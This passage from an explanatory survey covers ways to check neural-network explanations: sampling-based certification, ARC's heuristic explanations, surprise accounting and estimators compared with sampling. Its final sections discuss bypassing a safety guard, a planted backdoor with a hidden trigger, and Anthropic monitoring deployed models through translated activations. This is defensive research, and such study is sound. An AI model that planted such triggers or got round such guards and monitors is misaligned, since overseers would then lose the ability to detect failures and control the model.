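In one experiment, Asiaee simplified an MNIST network by keeping only some of the 512 neurons in its second hidden layer. The test replaced each kept activation, with probability p, with its value on another image, and made the same replacements in the original network. The best simplification kept 256 neurons. With p = 0.1, it chose the same digit as the original in 99.0% of trials, and 64 trials were enough to certify that the true figure was at least 90%. With p = 0.5, agreement fell to 68.9%, and no simplification reached 90%. The two figures measure agreement under different distributions of interventions,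 so a certified score means little unless the distribution is reported with it.

A second experiment tested circuits in GPT-2 on sentences like the earlier one about Anna and Tom. Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted sentence, restored the circuit's original activations and measured how much of the correct name's lead came back. Circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads all recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of it, and 357 trials were enough to certify that the largest circuit recovers at least 95%. The three-head circuit did slightly better than the seven-head one. Those three heads copy the name into the answer, so restoring them probably brings the answer back without showing how the model chose that name.

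The guarantee assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from the declared distribution and that the evaluator chose the claim in advance. Someone who tests 100 circuits and reports the best one needs a stricter threshold. Asiaee states that the method estimates a score reliably but can't establish whether the score measures the right thing.

Rare failures are also hard to detect from an average, as they are from the sampled checks of the axioms by Palumbo and colleagues. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million trials without a failure.

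### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate such rare events by reasoning from a network's weights. Its 2024 paper *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks. A proof has to assume the worst about every way a network's parts might interact, even when the interaction is irrelevant to the behaviour in question. This is why small errors compounded in the proofs about the max-of-four networks.

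To avoid this, the proof would have to show that the errors have no hidden pattern, and this kind of claim is very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although there is no known reason to doubt it. ARC proposes to reason about networks as people reason about π, using heuristic explanations. A heuristic explanation is a best guess based on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and the guess changes if someone later points out more.

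Interpretability researchers already rely on informal arguments in place of proofs. For example, when a neuron that detects curves feeds into a second neuron through suitable weights, they conclude that the second one detects curves too, without first proving that no other neuron cancels the signal.

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) tried the idea on a small transformer that finds the largest of ten numbers. Wu's program summarises each internal quantity by ten values, one for each tenth of its distribution, and combines quantities as if they were independent. In about three seconds, it estimated that the network gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.99992, close to the true figure of 0.99990. On 100 copies of the network with random noise in the weights, however, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, whereas a proved lower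 bound can only err by being too low.

### Counting surprise

ARC judges heuristic explanations by surprise accounting. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin that lands heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The total for an explanation is

surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first term counts the facts the explanation relies on that could have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows those facts.

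ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It has two halves that read the same eight true-or-false inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The wiring looks random, yet the output is TRUE for all 2^8 = 256 combinations of inputs.

| Facts in the explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
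| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss, which is 1 bit. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Specifying that the final gate is OR and not AND takes 1 bit, and it reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

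The NOT gates also follow a pattern across the 15 pairs of matching positions in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one position in each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both positions have one or neither does. Specifying this pattern takes 15 bits. It implies that the two halves tend to give different outputs, with a correlation that starts at −1 and halves at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the probability of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

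Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. One half is therefore the exact negation of the other by De Morgan's laws, under which, for example, "not (a and b)" is equivalent to "not a or not b". For any input, one half is true, so the final OR gate always gives TRUE and no surprise remains.

In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that in general. The total can also be a poor guide during the search, since noticing the NOT gates saved less than a tenth of a bit even though the complete explanation depends on it.

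The method gives a reason to reject some of the explanations in earlier sections. A lookup table can reproduce any behaviour, but every entry counts as surprise, so a shorter explanation, if one exists, should have less total surprise. ARC also proposes to stop searching once the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of selection that produced the behaviour, because there is then no reason to expect a better explanation.

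### Has the method beaten sampling?

Since 2025, ARC has mainly judged its methods by the simpler standard of whether they estimate a network's average output better than random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that, with a suitable explanation, an algorithm that reasons from the network's structure can always at least match sampling. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. The algorithm has to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

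The possible gain over sampling is largest for rare events. ARC imagines a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it once by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability with about a million runs and multiply the results.

So far, the clearest success is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks whose inputs follow a normal distribution. Network A shows how an average output can be calculated without sampling. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ReLU(x) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and so is the average of ReLU(−x). The network's average output is the sum of the two, about 0.798.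 Sampling would need about 360,000 inputs to bring the typical error down to 0.001.

In deeper networks, the values that reach later layers are no longer exactly normally distributed. The algorithm tracks their distribution with cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with averages and covariances and continues with measures of increasingly fine departures from the normal distribution. It updates the cumulants layer by layer without running the network on any input.

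The theorem establishes that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the algorithm reaches that error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. It covers only polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, and it applies to the average over random weights, so it guarantees nothing about any particular network. In tests on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. For rare events in networks with four hidden layers, the relative error stayed under 30% even for probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with the same amount of computation. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random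 MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised them for the hardware.

ARC then launched a public contest to improve on these algorithms. The first phase used networks with 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. But the entry ran every network on the same carefully spaced inputs, so it improved the sampling rather than reasoning from the weights. In *predicting a network without running*, another participant, jamesrahenry, also considered sampling the best approach in that phase.

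Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that the algorithm for random weights ignores. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks that includes some for finding the position of the second-largest number in a list:

- *10 parameters, two numbers:* ARC's researchers worked out the network's linear pieces from its weights and predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The total surprise was about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausibly as low as it can get.
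- *32 parameters, three numbers:* the estimate roughly matched sampling.
- *432 parameters, ten numbers:* the researchers found out what 5 of the 16 neurons approximately compute, but could not turn this into an estimate that competes with sampling. ARC would regard doing so as a major breakthrough.

The analysis of the smallest network goes through its linear pieces one by one, so path explosion rules it out for much larger networks.

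Some evidence on rare events also comes from trained language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several ways to estimate how often small transformers produce an unlikely output. Methods that use the model's internals outperformed plain sampling, according to the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025).

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives a less than even chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

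Success would also not produce the kind of explanation that most interpretability researchers want. ARC expects that a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use it to answer questions about the network's behaviour. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", its word for estimates derived from structure, so there is no theorem that a good estimate follows the steps of the network's computation.

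### Are formal guarantees indispensable?

Suppose a developer adds a component that is supposed to block harmful requests to a model, and claims that a certain pathway cannot bypass it. The claim covers every input in the stated set, so a million successful tests do not establish it. Neither does a tiny estimated probability of a bypass, because the estimate depends on the assumption that nobody has overlooked any structure. Some interpretability researchers conclude that formal methods are indispensable for claims that something is impossible, or that a repair leaves all other behaviour unchanged. They want exact claims about parts of a language model on limited sets of inputs, rather than a proof about the whole model on all possible text. A solver would search for a bypass and produce an example if there is one.

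Network A shows how an estimate can go wrong. For x spread evenly from −1 to 1, each hidden neuron exceeds 0.5 a quarter of the time. If we assume that the neurons are independent, we estimate that both exceed 0.5 a sixteenth of the time, making the output greater than 1. We can easily prove with linear bounds that this never happens. An estimate that is too low would be more dangerous. If the guard fails only when two one-in-a-million events coincide, assuming independence gives a probability of 10^−12. But if a single hidden trigger causes both events, as it would in a deliberately planted backdoor, the true probability is 10^−6, a million times higher.

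ARC's answer is to search thoroughly for structure while the network is training, so that the explanation includes whatever training puts there, including backdoors. People also trust many things that nobody has proved. Much software relies on cryptographic hash functions, for example, because experts have looked hard for weaknesses in them. Proofs also have limits, since for large models they cover only very small regions of inputs. And if the guard fails on a handful of inputs that will practically never occur, nobody can prove that it never fails, but an estimate could still show that the risk is negligible.

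The strength of this reply depends on who chooses the inputs. If they come from a known distribution, a reliable estimate of one failure in 10^12 may be enough. But an attacker looks for the exceptions and may find one even when the average probability of failure is low. The defenders of formal methods then have the better argument, provided that someone can complete the proof.

Anthropic has turned to work that depends on neither approach. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team was shifting its focus from full explanations of neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was proving feasible. Anthropic is starting to use these translations to monitor its deployed models,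 although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
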